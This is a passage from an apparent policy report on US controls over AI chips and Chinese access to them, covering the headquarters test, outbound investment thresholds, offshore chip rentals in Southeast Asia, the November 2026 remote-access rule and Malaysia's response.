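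Davis Polk argues that the advisory blurs the distinction between ownership and control. Under the published 50% rule, control of a company was not enough to block it, yet several of the advisory's warning signs are evidence of such control. The firm adds that many of these signs have innocent explanations, since wealthy people often put assets in trust for their children. The criticism seems fair, although OFAC had warned about sham transfers before and the advisory does not have the force of law. In practice, a restricted owner who drops from 60% to 49% can no longer rely on the percentage alone. The Affiliates Rule uses OFAC's percentage, but it is not clear that BIS would also adopt this approach.

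### The year of doubt over the headquarters test

The headquarters test for AI chips took effect on 17 November 2023. It required a licence to send advanced chips to a company anywhere in the world if the company or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

In January 2025 BIS moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into a new section of the regulations as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for such chips worldwide. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It had not repealed the older headquarters requirement, but that requirement was now in a section BIS had said it would not enforce. A cautious exporter would have kept applying for licences, while another could argue that they were no longer necessary.

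*BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) reports that on 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the announcement of May 2025 was a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, it could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress. The office could not make BIS enforce anything, so the finding mostly added to the confusion.

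On 31 May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the license requirement still applied to chips going anywhere outside the United States, because it predated the Diffusion Rule. On 17 June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the requirement also covered products containing the chips, so a seller could not avoid it by shipping complete servers.

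BIS had shown signs that it still regarded the ultimate parent as important. A January 2026 rule required applicants for certain chip licences to name remote users who were in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered there (BIS 2026). But that rule covered what applicants had to disclose, not whether a seller in Singapore had to apply.

The guidance also protected many existing installations. "Bona fide operators" of data centres could keep using and servicing chips they already had until BIS said otherwise. Rosenbaum and Levitt observe that BIS did not define the phrase. BIS also left "headquartered" undefined, although a company can have its registered office, its chief executive and most of its engineers in three different countries. For a year, then, a Chinese group's foreign subsidiary could argue that it needed no licence to buy chips, and if it now runs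 a genuine data centre, it can probably keep using them.

### A parent's duty under the outbound investment rules

The US Treasury's outbound investment programme, in force since January 2025, restricts American investment in Chinese technology companies. It combines several of the tests. A company counts as Chinese if it is incorporated in China, if it has its headquarters or main place of business there, or if Chinese parties together own at least half of it. The rules treat Hong Kong and Macau as part of China. Cedar would count as Chinese because of its owner, although it operates only in Singapore.

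For AI, the restrictions depend partly on the amount of computation used in training. An American may not make a covered investment in a Chinese company developing a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or more than 10²⁴ FLOP if the training data are mainly biological sequences. The investor must notify the Treasury if the model is trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. Separate provisions cover models meant for military, intelligence or surveillance use, and some of those provisions apply regardless of the amount of computation.

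An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 290,000 chip-days, or 29 days on 10,000 chips. The notification threshold is a hundred times lower, so the same 10,000 chips would reach it in about seven hours.

The programme also requires an American parent with more than half of the voting power in a foreign company or its board to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent that company from making an investment forbidden to Americans. The parent must also report the subsidiary's notifiable investments. Reasonable steps can include written agreements with the subsidiary, use of the parent's votes, staff training and audits. The duty falls on the parent, which American courts can reach. If a foreign court overruled the parent, as the French courts did in 1965, the parent could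 argue that it had taken all reasonable steps.

The US outbound investment rules would stop some offshore development. An American developer could not open a new company in Shanghai to train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, because the rules cover new ventures in China as well as share purchases. It could open one in Abu Dhabi, because the rules are about China's access to money and expertise. A state that wanted to limit its own developers everywhere could copy the duty these rules place on parent companies and apply it to subsidiaries in every country.

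The defence authorisation act for 2026, signed in December 2025, gave the programme a statutory basis. It added countries, including Russia and Iran, and technologies, including hypersonic systems and high-performance computing. It left the detailed rules to the Treasury, which proposed them in October 2026. The thresholds above remain in force while the rulemaking continues.

### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

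A private company can apply its own subsidiary test through its terms of service. Anthropic did not offer its Claude models in some countries, including China, but Chinese companies were buying access through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) excluded any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in an unsupported region. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could compel such companies to share data or help intelligence services wherever they operated, and that they might use Claude's outputs to train competing models.

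The policy combines an ownership test with a headquarters test and doesn't depend on a list, so it excludes Cedar. Its ownership threshold is more than 50%, slightly looser than the US government's, so a joint venture owned exactly half by a Chinese company does not meet it. But the policy also refers more generally to ownership structures that subject a customer to control from an unsupported region, which could cover the joint venture and perhaps Birch. *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reports an executive's estimate that the effect on revenue is in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

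By November 2026, Anthropic's terms also excluded employees of companies registered in an unsupported region, even if the employees worked elsewhere. The rule was older than the Russian media reports that called it a new ban, and Anthropic's list of supported countries had not changed since May, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026).

Anthropic can close an account anywhere in the world without having jurisdiction over the customer, but it has difficulty finding out who the customer is. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) reports a *Financial Times* finding that several Chinese companies were still using Claude. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reimbursed engineers who bought personal subscriptions and hid their location with VPNs. Other companies used foreign subsidiaries to reach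 Claude through Microsoft's cloud service. An ownership test does little against personal subscriptions, and when a cloud company sells the access, that company may be the only one that can check who owns the customer. Anthropic responded by tightening its detection and said it was working with partners to ban violators.

### Aivres, an American subsidiary of a listed company

Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, has been on the Entity List since 2023, but its California-based subsidiary Aivres is not listed. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation based on thousands of shipping records and other documents. The newspaper found that Aivres had exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. Computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then the company's most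 advanced, made up more than $3 billion of this. Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, ultimately used the servers. Nvidia replied that it does not support diversion and works with its partners to ensure that sales comply with US export rules.

The Affiliates Rule would not have restricted sales to Aivres even if it had been in force throughout. It covers only foreign companies, on the reasoning that a sale inside the United States is not an export. The headquarters test likewise applies only to chips sent abroad. A Chinese company's American subsidiary can therefore buy chips in California that its sister company in Singapore could not buy without a licence. When Aivres ships servers abroad, the controls depend mainly on who the foreign recipient is. If the recipient is an independent data-centre operator that rents the machines to a Chinese company, the ownership and headquarters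 tests may not restrict the shipment.

This gap exists even though Aivres is within American jurisdiction. The company is in California, so American officials can demand its records, search its offices with a warrant and prosecute its managers. The Entity List is a poor tool here because the law behind it provides for a list of foreign persons. But BIS can tell an individual exporter by letter that particular shipments need a licence, as it did with Nvidia in 2022. Sending Aivres such a letter would not require any foreign government's consent.

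## Chinese AI training in Southeast Asian data centres

Before November 2026, US export controls applied to shipments of chips but not to their remote use, so Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia that they needed a US licence to buy. Several of China's largest AI developers did this, mostly in Southeast Asia. A US rule then closed much of the gap.

### How an offshore training run works

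A property developer builds the data centre and arranges the electricity. A cloud operator leases space there, buys servers with Nvidia chips and installs them. The Chinese AI company, or one of its foreign subsidiaries, then pays the operator for computing time. Before November 2026 the operator could bring the chips into Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand without a US licence, as long as it did not fall under the headquarters test.

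Leasing is normal in Southeast Asia, where only 16% of data centres belong to the companies that use them (Garcia Herrero, 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). US private equity firms, regional conglomerates and operators with Chinese ties own the rest. According to Asia Times, some Chinese companies install their own server cabinets in someone else's building. A company that installs restricted chips this way has bought them, so the headquarters test applies.

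A *Wall Street Journal* investigation reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with training data on hard drives and rented about 300 Nvidia servers, which would mean about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. Developers can also send training data over a network, but drives make sense for images and video, which can fill several petabytes. A 10-gigabit line running at full speed needs more than nine days to carry one petabyte. CSIS says the engineers "smuggled" the drives, but according to Asia Times the *Journal* found no apparent breach of any law.

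US chip controls did not cover the model weights that the engineers brought home after training. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-centre company GDS, told Asia Times that "you can export your data to train your model. Then you import it back". A company may also leave a copy abroad to serve its foreign customers.

### The best-documented arrangements

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. The article, which The Irish Times republished as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, relied on two people with direct knowledge. They said offshore training had grown steadily since April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. The companies typically leased capacity from non-Chinese owners. The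 article did not name the data centres or give chip numbers, and neither company responded to the newspaper's questions.

More is known about the size of ByteDance's arrangement with Oracle, the American software and cloud company. The research firm SemiAnalysis says that ByteDance is Oracle's largest customer and that their biggest joint cluster is in Southeast Asia. According to a forecast from earlier in 2026, the cluster might reach the computing power of 250,000 B300s, which are among Nvidia's most advanced chips, by that summer. That would equal roughly 600,000 H100s. Because Oracle is American, the US government could regulate it without the host country's help.

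ByteDance has also rented from other providers. It was getting B200 chips through a Malaysian cloud company, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*. It gained access to more than 2,000 B200s in Norway through the British operator Nscale, according to Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. The formal customer was Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, which supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US share listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

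INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. The *Wall Street Journal* had traced the chips in November 2025. Aivres, Inspur's California subsidiary, sold 32 racks of 72 chips each to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million, and INF Tech became the user. Apparently no step required a US licence, although Inspur and INF Tech were both Chinese.

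Tencent, the owner of WeChat, gained access through a third party to chips run by Datasection, a Japanese company with sites mainly in Japan and Australia, according to a *Financial Times* report quoted by Wccftech. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the Japanese deal at $1.2 billion for 15,000 B200 chips. At 40% efficiency, a cluster of that size could reach the 10²⁵ FLOP limit in the US outbound investment rules in about nine days.

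### Rental, smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Just before the November 2026 rule, the same chip in the same Malaysian data centre could be lawful or unlawful under US law depending on who bought it, as the table shows.

| Arrangement | US position |
|---|---|
| A non-Chinese operator buys chips for Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese company | Lawful without a licence in most cases |
| The operator knows that the customer is training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence | May need a licence, as BIS warned in May 2025 |
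| A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary buys the chips itself | Needs a licence |
| The operator's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, but the seller doesn't know | Needs a licence; the operator may have deceived the seller |
| The operator buys chips for Malaysia and sends them on to China without a licence | Smuggling |

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is the main disputed case. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, cites press reports that Megaspeed was Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. US officials have examined whether some of the chips went to China. Megaspeed has denied breaking the rules, and Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion.

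C4ADS found that Megaspeed had a complicated group of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. This falls well short of showing a breach, because such ties would not mean that Megaspeed was headquartered in China, and renting chips to Chinese customers was lawful. To prove a breach, the US government would have to show that the company's ultimate parent was really based in China, or that chips had left the data centres for China.

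The evidence of smuggling elsewhere is firmer but covers much smaller amounts. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in about six months, often as part of larger contracts. Together, these shipments and purchases come to about 0.3% of Megaspeed's imports. C4ADS counted only chips that public documents explicitly mentioned, and considers its totals almost certainly too low.

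Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a much larger estimate, based partly on indictments and investigative reporting. It puts smuggling through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.) China may therefore have gained about as much computing power from smuggling as from renting.

Officials have sometimes confused chip smuggling with the remote use of chips abroad. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American systems. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and of using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. But remote use was generally lawful unless the Thai party had acquired the chips illegally. According to *The US is mapping how China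 rents the Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), the enforcement arm of BIS then began a review that listed countries with black markets that send chips to China separately from countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely.

### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

Cloud providers do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, so every total is an estimate. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put rented foreign capacity at 23% of China's computing power in 2026 and projected 32% for 2027. The Russian technology site ServerNews (2026), summarising a *South China Morning Post* article, gives the amounts behind these shares. China rented about 1 million of the roughly 4.6 million H100-equivalents it had access to in 2026, and was projected to rent 2.8 million out of 8.8 million in 2027.

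The institute calculated the total by adding Chinese-made chips, lawful imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud capacity. The last two figures are uncertain, and an error in either would change the percentage. The 2027 projection predates the new US rule, so it is probably too high.

King's May 2026 post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a wider range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. For the upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents of American chips sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services left 16 million, subtracting capacity set aside for leading US AI labs left 11 million, and sorting out the smaller buyers left 9 million. This is a very loose upper bound on Chinese use because it includes all the capacity that anyone could rent worldwide. The lower bound comes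 from press reports of actual deals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it. Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk used a simulation to estimate about 1 million.

These estimates are roughly similar for the amount rented but differ on how much computing capacity China has at home. ChinaTalk's figure of one million rented H100-equivalents would increase Chinese capacity by at least 80%, which implies that China has at most 1.25 million at home. The institute's figures put domestic capacity at 3.6 million, so renting a million would add only about 28%. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies a total of around 2 million at the end of 2025. Chips that China acquired during 2026 account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

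If the Oracle cluster really reached 250,000 B300-equivalents, it would make up more than half of the rented million by itself, so either that forecast was too high or the totals for all Chinese rentals are too low. The cluster could also be nearly as large as everything China was expected to acquire in 2026 through lawful imports, domestic production and illegal channels. A separate forecast put that total at about 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000.

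Garcia Herrero estimates how much data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese links. The base estimate, which counts known Chinese owners and tenants, is 32% of capacity in operation. The upper bound is 63% of total capacity and assumes that every unknown tenant is Chinese, which is very unlikely. Neither figure is comparable with the institute's 23%, because a Chinese-linked building may hold ordinary web servers and a Chinese owner may rent space to customers from elsewhere.

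### Why Southeast Asia, and what stayed in China

US licensing policy made Southeast Asia attractive because non-Chinese operators could import advanced chips into the four main host countries without a licence, whereas sales to the Gulf states had required one since 2023. Singapore had good network connections and many Chinese companies' regional offices, but it had little spare land or electricity, and its government had paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022. Developers built across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor, where land and electricity were easier to get.

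US controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, and American security objections led companies to route new undersea cables elsewhere. Without these obstacles, Hong Kong might have been the obvious location. Doug Adams, head of the data-centre business at the Japanese company NTT, told Asia Times that most customers with a choice now preferred Singapore and its neighbours.

Host governments wanted the investment and asked few questions about who used the machines. CSIS found that Southeast Asian countries were only beginning to consider rules for data centres. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship advanced American AI chips. The rule targeted smuggling and did not stop Chinese companies from using chips that stayed in Johor.

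Most Chinese computing remained in China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, compared with about 15 in the rest of the Asia-Pacific region. These figures cover all data centres, not only those for AI, and other published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

Chinese companies increasingly used domestic chips for inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests). They also kept some training in China because they were not allowed to send private data abroad, so a company adapting a model to a Chinese client's records had to do so there.

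The *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek trained its models entirely in China. DeepSeek had built a large cluster of Nvidia chips before the export bans and worked closely with Huawei, which stationed engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters in Hangzhou. It therefore had less need to rent data centre capacity abroad. It may still have benefited from breaches of the export controls, since a US congressional committee alleged in April 2025 that it had trained on restricted Nvidia chips.

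### Whether rental defeated the controls

Critics regard rental as a loophole because the export controls were meant to limit China's ability to train advanced models, and a model trained on chips in Malaysia is just as capable as one trained in China. CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) argues that American cloud infrastructure could be giving Chinese developers the computing power they lack. They could rent Blackwell chips, which the United States would not sell to China. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

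Others see rental as a lawful way to meet Chinese demand while keeping the chips in non-Chinese hands. Tom's Hardware points out that a tenant does not own the machines, may have to share them and depends on the operator's schedule. An operator can close an account and rent the same chips to someone else, but nobody can recall a chip smuggled to Shenzhen. The rent also pays for data centres, some run by American companies, in countries friendly to the United States.

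The power to cut off a tenant is real but weaker than this argument suggests. It stops future runs but doesn't affect weights the tenant has already taken home. The operator may also have strong reasons not to use it, as Nscale would have with a customer that supplied most of its revenue. BIS had no clear authority to order a cut-off before November 2026, because its powers had developed around physical goods.

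Operators that are not majority Chinese-owned can also have ties to China. DayOne, one of the region's largest operators, began as the international arm of the Chinese company GDS, which still owns 25% of it. Garcia Herrero counts DayOne as linked to China, mainly because of its business with ByteDance. Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion, or 64%, of a loan to ByteDance that was reportedly for data centres in Southeast Asia.

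Still, the controls remained fairly effective. ServerNews reports that the United States had about 16 times as much computing power for AI training as China, although the best Chinese models were only about six and a half months behind. The Institute for Progress attributes much of China's success in narrowing the gap between models to distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Renting chips abroad probably weakened the controls substantially, especially for companies that needed large clusters of the newest chips, but it did not make up for the chips China could not buy.

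Chinese companies seem to have considered their access valuable and insecure. On 12 November 2026, Reuters reported that some were trying to reserve foreign capacity before Washington tightened its rules. According to Reuters, one large Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to do so, and smaller AI labs were considering similar steps in Southeast Asia. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that the report relied on three unnamed people.

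## The US rule of November 2026 on renting AI chips abroad

On 16 November 2026, four days after the Reuters report, BIS released a rule aimed at large rentals of American AI chips to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November and requires licences rather than banning rentals. A supplier needs a licence to send chips to a data centre that will provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, and an operator needs one to start using its existing chips that way. BIS probably regulated the chips rather than the rentals themselves because American export law gives it clear power over goods, software and technology but not over services.

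### How American law follows a chip to Malaysia

The Export Administration Regulations cover any item in the United States and any American-made item anywhere in the world. They also cover foreign-made products if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of the product's value (the de minimis level), normally 25%.

The United States controls exports of Nvidia's chips through another rule, the foreign direct product rule, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. This rule treats foreign-made goods as subject to US control if they are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology. An Nvidia chip meets both conditions, because American engineers design it with American software and TSMC makes it partly with American machines. US export rules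 would therefore apply even to a chip that went from Taiwan to a data centre in Johor without entering the United States.

The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959 but became important for chips in 2020, when BIS extended it to chips made for Huawei. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September because it could not run its plants without American equipment. BIS later extended the rule to more goods, for instance in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The version for advanced AI chips now applies to shipments to any country. The November rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept this worldwide scope, which Morrison Foerster calls a major development.

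Whether an item subject to the regulations needs a licence depends on where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Under an end-use control, a seller needs a licence if it knows that the buyer will put the item to a specified use, even if the item could otherwise go to that country without one. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of that use, and BIS can infer knowledge when a seller deliberately avoids asking.

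The regulations still apply after delivery. Shipping an item from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and changing its user or use within a foreign country is an "in-country transfer". If a Malaysian operator sells its servers to a neighbouring company, both companies may have to comply with US law even if no American took part in the sale.

### Why renting escaped the controls

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A customer in Shanghai who rents a chip in Johor sends data and gets results back, but never receives the chip. BIS took a similar view of software, finding no export when foreigners used a program on an American server but could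 not download it.

This mattered little until October 2022, when the United States restricted the chips themselves. BIS could still set conditions on remote use when a shipment needed a licence. For example, a rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, required the recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. But most of the chips that Chinese companies rented in Southeast Asia had arrived without a licence, so BIS had no licence conditions to enforce.

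The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a licence for the rental itself, by adding remote access to the activities that BIS can control, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress. The House passed the current bill in January 2026, but the Senate does not appear to have passed it before BIS acted.

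BIS relied instead on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which let it issue the 132-page rule without first asking for public comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, CyberScoop). The rule is in force during the public comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027.

BIS issued the rule, but *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. (An executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never before seen BIS issue a rule it did not write, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Stan also notes that the rule followed the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

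### The licence for data centres with Chinese customers

The main part of the rule is a new end-use control, which BIS explains in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Suppliers need a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if they know the chips are for a data centre that will give certain companies access to a "significant volume" of computing power. These are companies that meet the headquarters test already used for chip buyers. The test covers Macau and the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS will decide licence applications case by case.

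ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary Spring counts as a Chinese customer because of its ultimate parent. The control applies to data centres in any foreign country, so it would cover new chips for Spring's use in Norway as well as in Malaysia.

A significant volume means more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP), added up across the chips the customers can use. BIS counts "linked data centres" together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing a cluster between two connected buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from what they provide to others.

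The control also covers later changes of use. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 5,000 chips to serve local banks, loses the contract and offers to rent them to a Chinese AI developer. The company now needs a US licence, even though the seller did nothing wrong and the chips have not moved. An operator that bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export would also need one. The de minimis exception does not remove this requirement, because a covered American chip remains controlled inside a foreign-made server.

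Operators that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they will "face future export restrictions", which means BIS is threatening their next delivery of chips. This is milder than declaring the continued service illegal, probably because an operator that carries on with an existing contract has not exported or transferred anything.

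Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shopping site or social network shows its users, are exempt because BIS considers them less of a security threat. The exemption could be large, since ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the biggest Chinese users of offshore computing, both depend on such systems. Its limits are also hard to enforce, because a customer can use the same chips to rank videos one month and train a language model the next. That change would require a licence, but an operator that doesn't inspect its customers' work might not notice it.

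### What 12 million TPP amounts to

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The limit is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s.

At 16 bits, 12 million TPP corresponds to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A training run that achieves 40% of this performs 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. It would take about 386 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit in the US outbound investment rules.

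Newer chips are faster, so fewer of them fit under the limit.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the limit | Days to 10²⁵ FLOP at 16 bits and 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | about 760 | 386 |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 330 | 386 |
| B300, fastest version | 60,000 | 200 | 579 |

The B300 takes longer because its TPP reflects its highest score, which comes from 4-bit arithmetic. That format is useful mainly for running finished models, and the chip's 16-bit speed has barely improved on the B200's. Developers can also train partly with 8-bit numbers, which would cut the time on H100s or B200s to as little as 193 days.

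Every documented rental with a known number of chips was well above the limit. INF Tech's rental in Indonesia was about seven times the limit, and Tencent's rental through Datasection was about 45 times the limit. The engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur rented about three times the limit if their servers held H100s.

A cluster at the limit can still train a large model. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters active per token. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which a cluster at the limit could perform in about four months. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years. The rule therefore mainly affects the largest training runs and large-scale services, and a Chinese university or start-up can still rent a few hundred chips.

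Operators may find it difficult to tell whose use counts towards the limit. In explaining the rule, BIS refers in one place to access by "an entity" and in another to services for "companies", so an operator with ten small Chinese tenants may not know whether to add their use together. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of aggregation among the main points on which industry should comment.

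### Licences for five countries

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others. The rule also restores older licence requirements for groups of countries that include China and the Gulf states.

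Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the five-country requirement, subject to reporting. Stan says the exempt companies report monthly, whereas Morrison Foerster says whoever exports or transfers the chips must report. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage in Johor over local, Japanese and European competitors, which have to wait for a licence. The end-use control still applies to the exempt companies. For example, Oracle can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence for its own cloud business, but it needs one if it knows the chips will provide ByteDance with more than 12 million TPP for language models.

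The five-country licence makes the end-use control easier to enforce because it lets BIS ask non-American operators in those countries about their customers before any chips arrive. Elsewhere, BIS mostly depends on the supplier to recognise a problem and apply for a licence, so Chinese developers may look for more capacity in countries such as Norway, Japan and Australia.

Chip factories must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The rule also reduces the ways of showing this when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. This change makes it harder for a Chinese company to have TSMC make its own AI chip through a designer in, say, Malaysia.

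### What the rule leaves open

The rule leaves much of the 2009 opinion in place. Wiley concludes that it narrows the exemption for cloud services but does not entirely overturn it. The companies that supply, own or operate the chips are responsible for getting a licence, and BIS has fewer legal means to act against the Chinese tenant. The rule also seems not to cover data centres in the United States, because a chip delivered from an American factory or importer to a site in Texas has not been exported. A Chinese company might still rent chips there, although an American operator would face much closer political scrutiny. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap if it became law.

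The rule also does not restrict the model weights that a tenant takes home. It removed the export classification that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for model weights.

A developer could also split its work by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, none of which would exceed the limit or see more than a tenth of the work. Training one large model across ten sites is slow because the chips need to exchange data constantly, and if the developer connected the sites closely, they might count as linked. But the developer could run separate experiments at each site, generate training data or serve its existing models.

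Hidden customers are probably a bigger problem. BIS requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. A Singapore reseller with local directors could still rent chips and pass access on to a company in Shenzhen. The rule covers this indirect access, but the operator has to discover it. Technical checks on a chip's location would not help, because the chip would be where the operator said it was.

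Non-American chips offer only a limited way around US controls. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaking US export rules, because Huawei had probably developed or made them with American technology. A chip made entirely without such technology would be outside US control, but Chinese factories can't yet make enough advanced chips even for Chinese customers.

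Another gap concerns Chinese models run by companies other than their developers. In their commentary *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen (2026) count at least 16 providers outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model. These providers use American chips to serve the model to customers around the world. This helps Chinese models spread and can earn money for their developers, but the rule does not appear to restrict it when neither the provider nor the customer is Chinese.

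Whether past rentals were legal is in dispute. Morrison Foerster considers several of BIS's assertions about earlier deployments for Chinese companies "significant but contestable". If some of those deployments already needed a licence, the operators and their suppliers could face penalties for what they did before November 2026. Wiley writes that export controls did not previously bar remote access, which favours the operators. BIS would have a better case if the operator was Chinese-owned, or knew that a customer was working on weapons or military intelligence. For an ordinary rental, BIS would have to explain why companies could not rely on advice it gave in 2009 and repeated in 2014.

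### Reactions in Malaysia

Malaysia, where Chinese companies did much of their offshore training, chose to cooperate. On 18 November Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told Reuters that data centres should comply with the rule, and said it would give investors "clear direction" (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also planned to ask Washington how the licences would work and what the rule meant for services to third parties. Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports by data-centre tenants. Johari said "we cannot simply accuse" and wanted shipping documents before taking action.

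Others in Malaysia wanted more help for companies dealing with the new licences (The Star, *Clearer US chip rules sought*, 2026). The next day, a deputy minister told parliament that the country would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

Malaysia went further on 24 November, after BIS had put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. Its investment agency prepared to advise every data-centre operator not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. Two of the seven are Malaysian (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). One of them, Speedmatrix, had reportedly run Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba. Malaysia was helping to apply American restrictions, unlike the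 French and Dutch courts in the Fruehauf and Sensor cases.

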